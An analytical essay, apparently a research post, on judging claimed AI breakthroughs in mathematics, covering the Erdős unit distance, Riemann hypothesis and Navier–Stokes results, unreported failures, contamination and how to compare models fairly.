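The nine mathematicians agreed that the result was impressive. Noga Alon, who had often heard Erdős mention the problem in lectures, wrote that the model had done what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. Several of the nine also tried to explain why nobody had found the result in 80 years.

Much of the explanation is that nearly everyone believed Erdős. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thought that finding the construction required an unlikely combination: a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the right part of number theory. The model, however, spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar,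 who read it. It went quickly through ideas from across mathematics, then worked out the crucial one methodically.

Sawin added a technical reason. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one other number system and let the region of points grow. Every choice of system gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that changing the system could help. The improvement appears only if one keeps the region fixed and lets the number system grow. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size increase but found it "a very scary dynamic", with many choices to make and little intuition to guide them. He suspects that models have an advantage in such situations because they can keep going without getting overwhelmed.

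Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the model's result, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing size. He thought the full series would be fairly short, and guessed that the Guth–Katz proof would have needed a much longer one. He first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. Scientific American reported that other experts said a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer mathematically. Still, Gowers bet that models would soon solve many problems that would be hard to explain away as easier than expected. The results of October and November support his prediction.

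Melanie Matchett Wood came closest to proposing a human reference case. She believes that if the same experts had been assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had worked for as long as they spent studying the model's solution, they would have found one. That is plausible, but those experts would have had a hint that the model lacked, namely that a counterexample was worth looking for. Gowers thought this hint carried far more information than the result of a coin toss, since almost everyone believed there was no counterexample. Wood herself noted that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group.

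These explanations all compare the model with people. Older language models were also trained on a wide range of text, and they too could keep working on a problem with no career at risk. If broad knowledge and persistence fully explained the result, an older model with enough computing power should also have been able to find the construction.

### How often models found the counterexample

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. The announcement identifies them just as "our models", doesn't specify whether any were older, and gives the rates only in a chart. By Understanding AI's reading of the chart, the internal model solved the problem about half the time with the largest token budget.

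With a success rate of about half, the new model would fail on its first try about as often as it succeeded, so a single failure by an older model would have shown very little about the difference between them. A fair comparison would need the older model's success rate at the same budget, which OpenAI was in a position to measure.

Some evidence comes from outside the company. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Understanding AI reasonably concluded that generally available models might be able to make other discoveries that nobody had thought to try for.

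This suggests that the technical part of the proof did not require a new generation of models. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would have found the construction unaided, because the person who chose the hint already knew the solution. By Gowers's measure, a short hint can account for much of a problem's difficulty. The internal model was probably better than GPT-5.5, since it needed no hint, but by less than the headlines implied.

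### The Riemann hypothesis

For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November, with no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a serious number theorist who came to Anthropic from the Harvard Society of Fellows. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7.

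In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports an independent check of the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, separately written kernel checked the roughly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein also posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide still assumes thirteen of the proof's ingredients without proving them, so readers have to look those up in the Lean code or wait for them.

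*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report on the months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude that led to Alpöge's proof. This makes it hard to say what counts as one attempt. One can run the unit distance prompt twenty times and count the successes, but repeating Alpöge's work would require an equally good number theorist who had months to spare and didn't already know the result.

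In August, though, Anthropic described an earlier attempt. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas of its own, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". Claude produced 31 million tokens over the two sessions.

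Claude made partial progress on the hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros lie on the centre line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. An independent proof by a different method later reached the same bounds, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier, but the full proof arrived about three months later.

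The August attempt is the closest comparison for the November proof because it came from the same company, was aimed at the same problem, and had a large budget that Anthropic reported. It is still a weak comparison, since the formula allows a success rate of up to 78 percent even if the two sessions count as independent attempts. No one thinks the August model's rate was near that high, but that belief rests on the long history of failures by people, and the two sessions add almost nothing to that evidence.

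The bigger problem is that the people changed along with the model. Sumner offered encouragement, while Alpöge gave months of guidance in his own field. The outcomes are so far apart that Claude probably improved at least somewhat between August and November. But the August model never had months of guidance from Alpöge, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the model, from Alpöge, or from the additional time.

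### Whether the October result can stand in

Between those two dates, OpenAI published a proof that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of 7/8. According to *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), the paper, dated 30 September, also covers Dirichlet L-functions and a further family of related functions. It could serve as a reference case because it shows what a leading company's best model had managed on the same subject seven weeks before the full proof. OpenAI had strong reasons to publish a proof of the whole hypothesis if it had one, so the partial result suggests that its model had not found one by then.

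But this compares OpenAI's model in September with Anthropic's in November. Any difference could reflect the passage of time or a difference between the companies, so the comparison can't show how much either company's models had improved. It is also unclear how much effort went into OpenAI's result. OpenAI said the result did not come from its standard procedure, which used about three hours of computing per result on average, and Leech and colleagues infer that this one took far more. We also don't know whether OpenAI's model tried to prove the full hypothesis and fell short, or had a narrower goal from the start.

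The partial results can't be measured on a common scale either. Claude's August theorem is about how many zeros are on the line, and the remaining third could be almost anywhere in the strip. OpenAI's theorem rules out stray zeros in part of the strip, but doesn't limit how many there are in the rest. Neither theorem implies the other. Excluding a quarter of the strip doesn't mean that a quarter of the work is done, since the methods that reach 7/8 might be unable to reach 1/2.

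Publication changed the conditions as well. Mathematicians started building on the 7/8 theorem almost at once. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) pushed the boundary further in and included its own Lean proofs. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* used the theorem to lower the upper bound on a constant that is zero if the Riemann hypothesis is true, from 0.2 to about 0.14. By November, any model with web access could read all of this. Whether or not Alpöge and Claude used it, they had more literature available than OpenAI's model had in September. The October result is therefore useful for showing how far the field had got by then, but it is a poor reference case for Claude.

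### Rerunning older models

The obvious remedy is to make the missing measurements now. Researchers would take an older model whose training ended before the solution appeared, give it the same prompt and computing budget as the new model, turn off web access, run it many times, and count every failure.

Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, came close to this. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if you form all the sums and all the products of pairs from a set of n numbers, one of the two collections must have close to n² distinct members. For example, the numbers from 1 to n have few distinct sums but many products, while the reverse is true of the powers of two. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues, inspired by the unit distance result, showed that the conjecture is false for the real numbers. Alpöge then announced that an agent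 based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved the same thing, but didn't report how often it succeeded or what it cost.

Huang used a version of GPT-5.5 Pro dated 23 April 2026, before anyone had published a disproof, and switched off its tools and web search. A simple program prompted the model to plan a proof, write it out, and look for mistakes. The proof was correct in 7 of 8 attempts, and in the other the model pointed out the gap it could not close. By the same reasoning as before, this puts the true success rate above about 53 percent. Each attempt took about 132,000 tokens of reasoning, less than half a percent of what Claude used on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Two of the proofs used a construction that appears in none of the published ones, which is further evidence that the model was not recalling an answer.

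Huang showed that a public model released before Claude Mythos could also solve the problem, and usually did. Someone who had heard only about Mythos might have thought that solving it took one of the newest models. Models may be able to solve a problem well before one of them first does.

Huang's prompt included two hints, that the conjecture was false and that mathematicians had recently proved and accepted this. Huang notes that one could remove the first hint by asking for a proof in some runs and a disproof in others, at about twice the cost. The assurance that a proof exists may matter just as much, because it helps keep the model from giving up. But a tester can give that assurance falsely, much as Barreto and Price presented an open Erdős problem as easier than it was. The hints are therefore less unfair than they look, as long as every model in the comparison gets them.

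*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reran models on a larger scale, giving seven publicly available models three hours per attempt on each of 40 problems that had been solved in 2026. A success required a full Lean proof. Without web access, the models solved between 0 and 7 of the 40. With it, the best model solved 27, but in 167 of the 181 successes with web access, the model had first fetched a published solution. On one of the Erdős problems, none of the 28 attempts without live web access succeeded, while 11 of the 14 attempts with it did, each after the model opened the problem's web page or discussion thread, which links to the proof.

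These results are some evidence of a real gap. AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, but the seven models could rarely reproduce such work in three hours. Most of the successes without live web access came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions. The gap may be smaller than it seems, because writing a complete Lean proof in three hours is harder than finding an argument, and the original solvers may have had much more time. Each model also had only one attempt per problem under each set of conditions. Forty problems are enough to estimate a model's average success rate, but a single failure on, say, the cycle double cover conjecture is weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

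In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on the instructions. Without web access or prompts to continue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved none of the 40 problems, so by the formula its average success rate under those conditions was at most about 7 percent. It often stopped within minutes, so Yao and colleagues also ran a version in which the software repeatedly told it how much time was left and asked it to continue. In that version it solved 4 problems, or 10 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol's total rose from 2 to 7. OpenAI seems to have noticed something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture after being told not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

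This complicates giving two models the same conditions. An identical prompt may suit the newer model but make the older one less likely to try, and an identical budget does little to make the comparison fair if one model stops after two minutes. Most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's extended attempts stalled, with repeated statements in its output that it could make no progress. A careful tester would try several prompts on each model and report the best result for each, which multiplies the cost.

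Contamination can also occur before a proof is published. If a company's model found the proof, the company may have trained later models on it, whatever their stated training cutoff. Yao and colleagues therefore excluded problems that an earlier model from the same company had solved. After they also accounted for the dates of the solutions, only 15 of the 40 problems remained for OpenAI's models.

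Outsiders cannot run such tests on unreleased models, but the companies could, and fairly cheaply. OpenAI said it spent no more than about $2,000 finding each of its August results. At that price, twenty attempts per problem with the previous model would cost about $40,000 and would be enough to distinguish a 50 percent success rate from one below 14 percent.

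## Counting the failures as well as the successes

Rerunning older models on a solved problem shows how they compare on that problem. Because the problem was included only after an earlier attempt succeeded, the results can't be used to estimate how often any of the models solves open problems in general. That estimate also requires a list of the problems the model failed to solve, which companies seldom provide.

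### What unreported failures can and cannot hide

Medicine has long had this problem. Researchers commonly accept that a drug works if luck alone would produce such a good result less than 5 percent of the time. A company that tests 20 useless drugs can therefore expect about one to pass. If it publishes only that trial, readers will find nothing wrong with the paper and will believe that the drug works.

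When a proof is checked in Lean, the number of failed attempts has no bearing on whether it is correct, because a wrong proof doesn't pass the check by luck, however many wrong proofs the model writes. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper about a test made of open problems, states that "an accepted proof is a proof". One success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem of that kind, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so.

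The worry from medicine also applies when people check the proofs by eye. If a model writes 1,000 wrong proofs and 20 correct ones, and reviewers catch 99 percent of the wrong ones, about ten wrong proofs would still be published. Together with the 20 correct ones, that would make a third of the published proofs wrong.

Lean also can't prevent two other mistakes, and both are more common among a model's successes than among all the problems it tried. The first is a badly stated problem. A slip in the wording can make a conjecture trivially true or false, so a model that works through a long list will tend to solve the faulty entries. Such slips are common. Google's Formal Conjectures project, which collects conjectures written in Lean, held 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had by then merged 511 corrections, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from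 the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). The team that made this dataset wrote 50 published theorems in Lean by hand and reviewed them, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the Lean versions.

The second mistake is to count a problem as open when somebody has already solved it. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Thomas Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

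A few problems wrongly listed as open can account for most of a model's successes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 problems listed as open have a forgotten solution. A model that finds an answer to half of those 20, and to 0.5 percent of the other 980, will have about 15 successes. Ten of them will be old results, although only one problem in 50 was wrongly listed.

### Four solutions from a one-in-a-thousand chance

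Even when every solution is correct and new, a long list can make a weak model look strong. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving any given problem, and a company gives it 4,000 problems, once each. The expected number of solutions is the number of problems times the chance on each:

4,000 × 0.001 = 4

If a model has an independent 0.1 percent chance of solving each of 4,000 problems, the chance that it fails on all of them is 0.999^4000, or about 1.8 percent. It therefore has about a 98 percent chance of solving at least one, and about a 96 percent chance of solving between one and eight.

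Suppose a company's model tries 4,000 open problems and solves four. The company could truthfully announce that its model had solved four open problems, but a mathematician who gave the model a problem from the same list would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a solution. A model that solves 40 percent of the problems it tries would also produce four solutions if it tried ten. Readers couldn't tell the two models apart unless the announcement included the number of problems tried.

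Four solutions are just as useful to mathematics whether they took ten attempts or 4,000. But the missing number of attempts matters to someone who is deciding whether to rely on the model, or who wants to know how much better it is than the last one.

### Early sweeps of the Erdős problems

In early 2026, a Google DeepMind team gave its Gemini model 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open. An AI screened the answers, then human experts judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new. The team counted 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the other eight problems already had answers in the literature.

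*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, explains why 13 out of 700, or about 1.9 percent, should not be treated as a success rate. The 13 combine solving problems with finding old papers, which are different skills, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. Counting only the new solutions gives 5 out of 700, or 0.7 percent. That figure could be a little too low, since the first screening may have thrown out some correct answers.

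So more than half of the 13 were old results, like the forgotten solutions in the example. Kevin Weil's October 2025 announcement had run into the same difficulty.

According to Quanta Magazine, an agent in the other Google DeepMind effort solved nine of 353 problems, or about 2.5 percent.

There is no comparable success rate for the hobbyists who used GPT-5.2 Pro in January, because nobody knows how many problems people tried. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard these problems as low-hanging fruit. One of them, Problem 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

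Terence Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which covers the period up to the end of June 2026. It is a valuable record of what people have reported, but it can't yield a success rate, because people who get nothing useful from a chatbot have little reason to report it. Counts of research papers have the same limitation. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys claims about open problems in papers on AI-assisted mathematics, and warns against reading its list as a definitive count of the problems that AI has solved.

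Bloom's site at least gives a rough upper limit on how many problems AI solved. It listed 420 settled problems on 31 October 2025 (685 of 1,105 were open) and 565 on 1 September 2026 (652 of 1,217 were open), a rise of 145 in ten months. AI can't have solved many more than that, and probably solved far fewer, because the 145 also include problems that people solved, old solutions that turned up, and problems that Bloom added after someone had solved them. People were constantly giving these problems to models during those months, so most of the 652 unsolved entries are probably failures that nobody wrote up.

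### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August without saying how many problems Astra had tried, as Willison noticed the same day. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results". This suggests that OpenAI may have had other solutions that it chose not to publish, so the count of successes may be incomplete too.

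OpenAI wrote that the "total number of tokens" needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. This could mean $2,000 for each problem or for all ten together. Willison took it to mean less than $2,000 each, which is the more cautious reading. On either reading, there is no sign that the figure includes tokens spent on problems that Astra failed to solve.

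On 2 September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of about 2 percent. The rumour has no named source, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates how much the missing number of problems tried could matter. If Astra had spent $2,000 on each of 500 problems, the total would have been $1 million, or $100,000 per published solution, which is 50 times the $2,000 most readers would have assumed.

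A 2 percent rate would still have been impressive. Few specialists would expect to settle one in 50 problems that had been stuck for a decade, let alone in fields as far apart as group theory and lattice cryptography. If true, the rumour would mean that Astra was less dependable than the announcement implied, but it would not diminish the ten proofs.

### The October release

OpenAI disclosed more in October, including that it had tried roughly 4,000 problems. It sorted its 722 papers into 372 groups of results, which is about 9.3 percent of the number of problems tried.

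That figure depends on what counts as a success. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. On 10 October, 42 percent had a complete Lean proof. Other early counts were closer to a third, perhaps because OpenAI was still adding proofs.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
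|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The groups don't match the problems exactly either. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow catalogued part of the release. In his catalogue, the 40 groups in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, and one group covers both the Courtade–Kumar conjecture and the Hellinger conjecture. If OpenAI counted those as two problems when it gave them to the model, then 372 is slightly too low a count of the problems solved. The 9 percent is therefore best treated as a rough figure.

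Errors have changed the tally very little. OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These numbers are a minimum, because they cover only the first four days, when specialists had read very little of the release. OpenAI warned in its repository that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

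But even if a quarter of the results without Lean proofs turned out to be wrong, that would remove 54 of the 372, and the success rate would fall only from 9.3 to about 8 percent. The formalized results could also contain errors, because as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that all the Lean statements matched the original problems. This was easy to check for the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, whose statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of zeta.

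The October numbers rule out the most sceptical explanation, that OpenAI gave a weak model a very long list and got lucky. A model with a 0.1 percent chance on each problem would have solved about four. OpenAI's model produced about 39 times as many, even if we count only the results with Lean proofs.

Including the failures raises the cost per result. ChatGPT Pro spent an average of about three hours thinking per result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If it spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the 4,000 problems took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000, so each published result would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The failures may have taken longer, since a model that finds a proof can stop. Still, $11,000 is much less than it costs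 to employ a mathematician for a year.

An average of 9 percent can also describe two very different models. One has about a 9 percent chance of solving each problem, while the other is certain to solve 372 of them and has no chance on the rest. Running the model on the whole list again would distinguish them. The first would solve only about 35 of the original 372, along with some 340 new ones, so more computing would bring many more solutions. The second would solve the same 372 again, however much computing it used. The actual model is presumably somewhere in between.

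### Nine percent and 45 percent

Leech and colleagues point out that the October rate is lower than the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They take the 45 percent figure from a post by Elliot Glazer and don't say which problems it covers, so one can't conclude anything from the difference.

The reason is that a success rate depends on the list as much as on the model. Consider a model that solves half of the neglected problems it tries and 5 percent of the well-studied ones. On a list where nine problems in ten are neglected, it will solve 45.5 percent:

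0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5%

On a list where only one problem in ten is neglected, the same model will solve 9.5 percent:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%

The choice of problems could therefore explain the whole difference between 45 and 9 percent. It could even make a better model look worse. If a new model solved 60 percent of the neglected problems and 8 percent of the well-studied ones, it would score 13.2 percent on the second list, far below the old model's 45.5 percent on the first.

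The research group Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved Erdős problems he considered both significant and difficult. He picked 68, about a tenth of those open in August 2026, and roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of that standard by then. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the main run.

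| Attempt | Where the problems came from | Number tried | Number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, early 2026 | Entries marked open on Bloom's site | 700 | 5 apparently new |
| Google DeepMind's agent | Erdős problems already written in formal logic | 353 | 9 |
| Astra, August 2026 | Problems with no main progress for ten years | Not given | 10 published |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by Epoch AI | Bloom's choice of significant, difficult problems | 68 | 2 |
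| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | Open problems from many fields | About 4,000 | 372, some partial |

Where we know how many problems were tried, the success rates are 0.7, 2.5, 3 and 9 percent. Some of this rise is surely progress, but the rates aren't directly comparable. Gemini's list included many obscure questions, while Bloom had picked the 68 for their difficulty, so the real difference between those two models is probably larger than the one between 0.7 and 3 percent. The October figure has the opposite bias because it includes partial results, which Epoch AI did not accept. Epoch AI also required each model to write its proof in Lean within a fixed budget. Nobody can correct for all these differences afterward, so to measure progress, one would have to run several models on the same list.

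### What a full report would contain

A full report would start with a list of problems that the company chose before the first attempt, and would explain how it chose them. A company that picks its list afterwards can leave out a whole field in which its model did badly. Medical researchers similarly register their trials in advance so that they can't quietly drop the ones that fail.

The list will still need corrections, and the report should record them. Yao and colleagues audited the collection of open problems behind their own tests and removed one question in group theory because its answer was already in the literature. They also rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous question in logic, because it follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If both questions had been included, a model could have scored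 two easy successes on what looked like hard open problems.

The report would also give the number of attempts on each problem, the result of each, and the total cost, including failures. It would define what counts as a partial solution and include all the prompts. This would address part of Gary Marcus's complaint about disclosure.

Epoch AI's report comes close to a full count of failures and successes. The list of 68 problems and the software are both public. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget. The models had no internet access, and nobody had published a solution to any of the problems by August 2026.

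Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. It left these out of the official score because they did not follow the same rules. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
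| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model also made 172 attempts on the other 63 problems, and every attempt failed. It solved two problems every time, three some of the time, and most never, so it resembles neither a model that always solves the same 9 percent of problems nor one with a 9 percent chance of solving each problem. The main run missed three problems that the model could solve, so a single attempt per problem underestimates how many problems a model can solve.

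The costs show most clearly why failures belong in the report. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The successful attempts account for about $5,000 of that, so nearly 98 percent of the money went on attempts that failed. If a company left out the failures, it could truthfully announce five solved problems at under $1,400 each, because no single solution cost more than $1,384.

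Epoch AI acknowledges that its method counts a model as failing when it finds a correct argument but can't finish writing it in Lean. That step can take a lot of extra work. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized. The 3 percent score is therefore a low estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra could find a proof. OpenAI's October count avoids this bias by accepting results without Lean proofs, but it is more likely to include errors.

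GPT-6 Astra was unreleased when Epoch AI tested it, so outsiders can measure a company's newest model if the company gives them access. A company can also do much of this measurement itself. OpenAI has already reported the number of problems it tried in October, and the most useful addition would be a list of the roughly 3,600 on which its model failed. Mathematicians could then see which fields and kinds of question were hardest for the model. The list could also be used to test the next model, because most of those problems would still have no published solution for it to recall. If the next model had the same amount of computing, the number it solved would directly measure how much it had improved.

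## Separating the model from people, earlier literature and computing power

Testing the next model on OpenAI's unsolved problems would change only the model, but other things usually change too between one announcement and the next. The new model may have found the answer in an old paper, had more help from people, run inside a better harness or used far more test-time compute. Any of these can make it look much better than its predecessor even if the model itself has hardly improved.

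| What else changed | How it can look like a better model | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier literature | The model finds or adapts an answer that people already had | A specialist's search, a log of the pages the model opened, a rerun without web access |
| Human direction | People pick the promising route or correct mistakes along the way | Every prompt and message, with its time |
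| Harness | Software splits up the work and discards bad arguments | Runs of the new model without the harness, and of the old model inside it |
| Test-time compute | The model works for longer, or many copies work at once | Success rates for both models at several budgets |

Earlier literature is especially hard to rule out as the source of a solution, because turning off a model's web access doesn't remove what it learned in training. The company can at least search its training data for the solution, but outsiders can't.

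### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the news but called the ten problems unsolved, although their solutions had already been published. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades.

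Thomas Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI had fallen for its own hype, as The Decoder reported. Both men worked for competitors, but Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

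GPT-5 was still useful, because it found ten solutions that Bloom, who knows this literature very well, had missed. Such papers can be hard to find with an ordinary search, because an author may use different terms from Erdős or may not realize that a theorem answers one of Erdős's questions. Finding them requires recognizing that two differently worded statements mean the same thing. Finding these solutions also serves Bloom's purpose for his list. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he hoped mathematicians could clear up many of the more obscure problems and be left with a core of interesting ones.

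Weil's version described a different and, at the time, much more surprising ability. The mistake was easy to catch because the model's answers were references that anyone could look up. It is much harder to tell how much of a result comes from the literature when a model extends an idea from a paper, as happened with the Navier–Stokes equations.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked the Navier–Stokes problem

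The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official wording allows four answers. Two of them, A and B, are that the motion always stays smooth. The other two, C and D, are that it can break down even if any outside force on the fluid is smooth. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force stirs a fluid from rest into a vortex that stretches, shrinks and spins ever faster, while the total energy stays finite.

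OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a large and closely managed effort. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. It then put groups of agents to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI suggested versions A and B to some groups and versions C and D to others.

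One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof. The staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

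The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. OpenAI says its staff stepped in repeatedly, whereas Scientific American had relayed an allegation that the company finished the job with a single prompt.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude used on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That is more than 1,000 times what OpenAI said it spent to find any of its August results.

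The Euler result is better evidence about the model itself, partly because it took much less computing. Its 100 agents used about 5,000 agent-hours over 50 hours, while the 10,000 agents in the other run could have used as many as 880,000 over 88 hours. OpenAI also had less reason to steer the agents on Euler, which it considered a warm-up problem. But it hasn't reported how an older model performs on the Euler problem with the same number of agents and the same amount of time.

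### The mathematics behind the proof

Both the agents and their human competitors relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. In the previous decade, most researchers had looked for singularities by simulating a fluid on a computer and then proving that the simulation's errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation introduced a method that needs no computer. According to Quanta Magazine, he and Córdoba, his adviser, produce a singularity by combining infinitely many layers of flow, none of which has a singularity on its own.

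The difficulty was keeping the outside force smooth, as the prize problem requires. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force for all the layers could be rough. By 2023 the two men had produced singularities in a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining step was to build a similar cascade in which the total force stayed smooth.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 166-page paper also places its construction in a line of research that includes their work. So the agents built on earlier research, but they did not copy a finished proof, because nobody had published one with a smooth force.

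Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had begun collaborating privately about a year earlier, starting from the same research. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) reports that they used Claude and Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean had checked their proof by 22 August.

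This is the closest comparison for OpenAI's result. It shows that two experts directing models available before September could overcome the problem of the rough force for the Euler equations. Viscosity makes Navier–Stokes harder, and the pair had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version of that problem. OpenAI's system went further, but it also had a newer model and an enormous amount of computing power, and we can't tell from these two efforts which of those mattered more.

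### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster published a statement shortly before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. The two had been putting all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex, so he asked the company whether it had trained its model on those sessions. In the passage Willison quotes, Buckmaster says OpenAI did not answer that question but told him that the model did not look up user data. He doesn't claim to know that OpenAI used the drafts.

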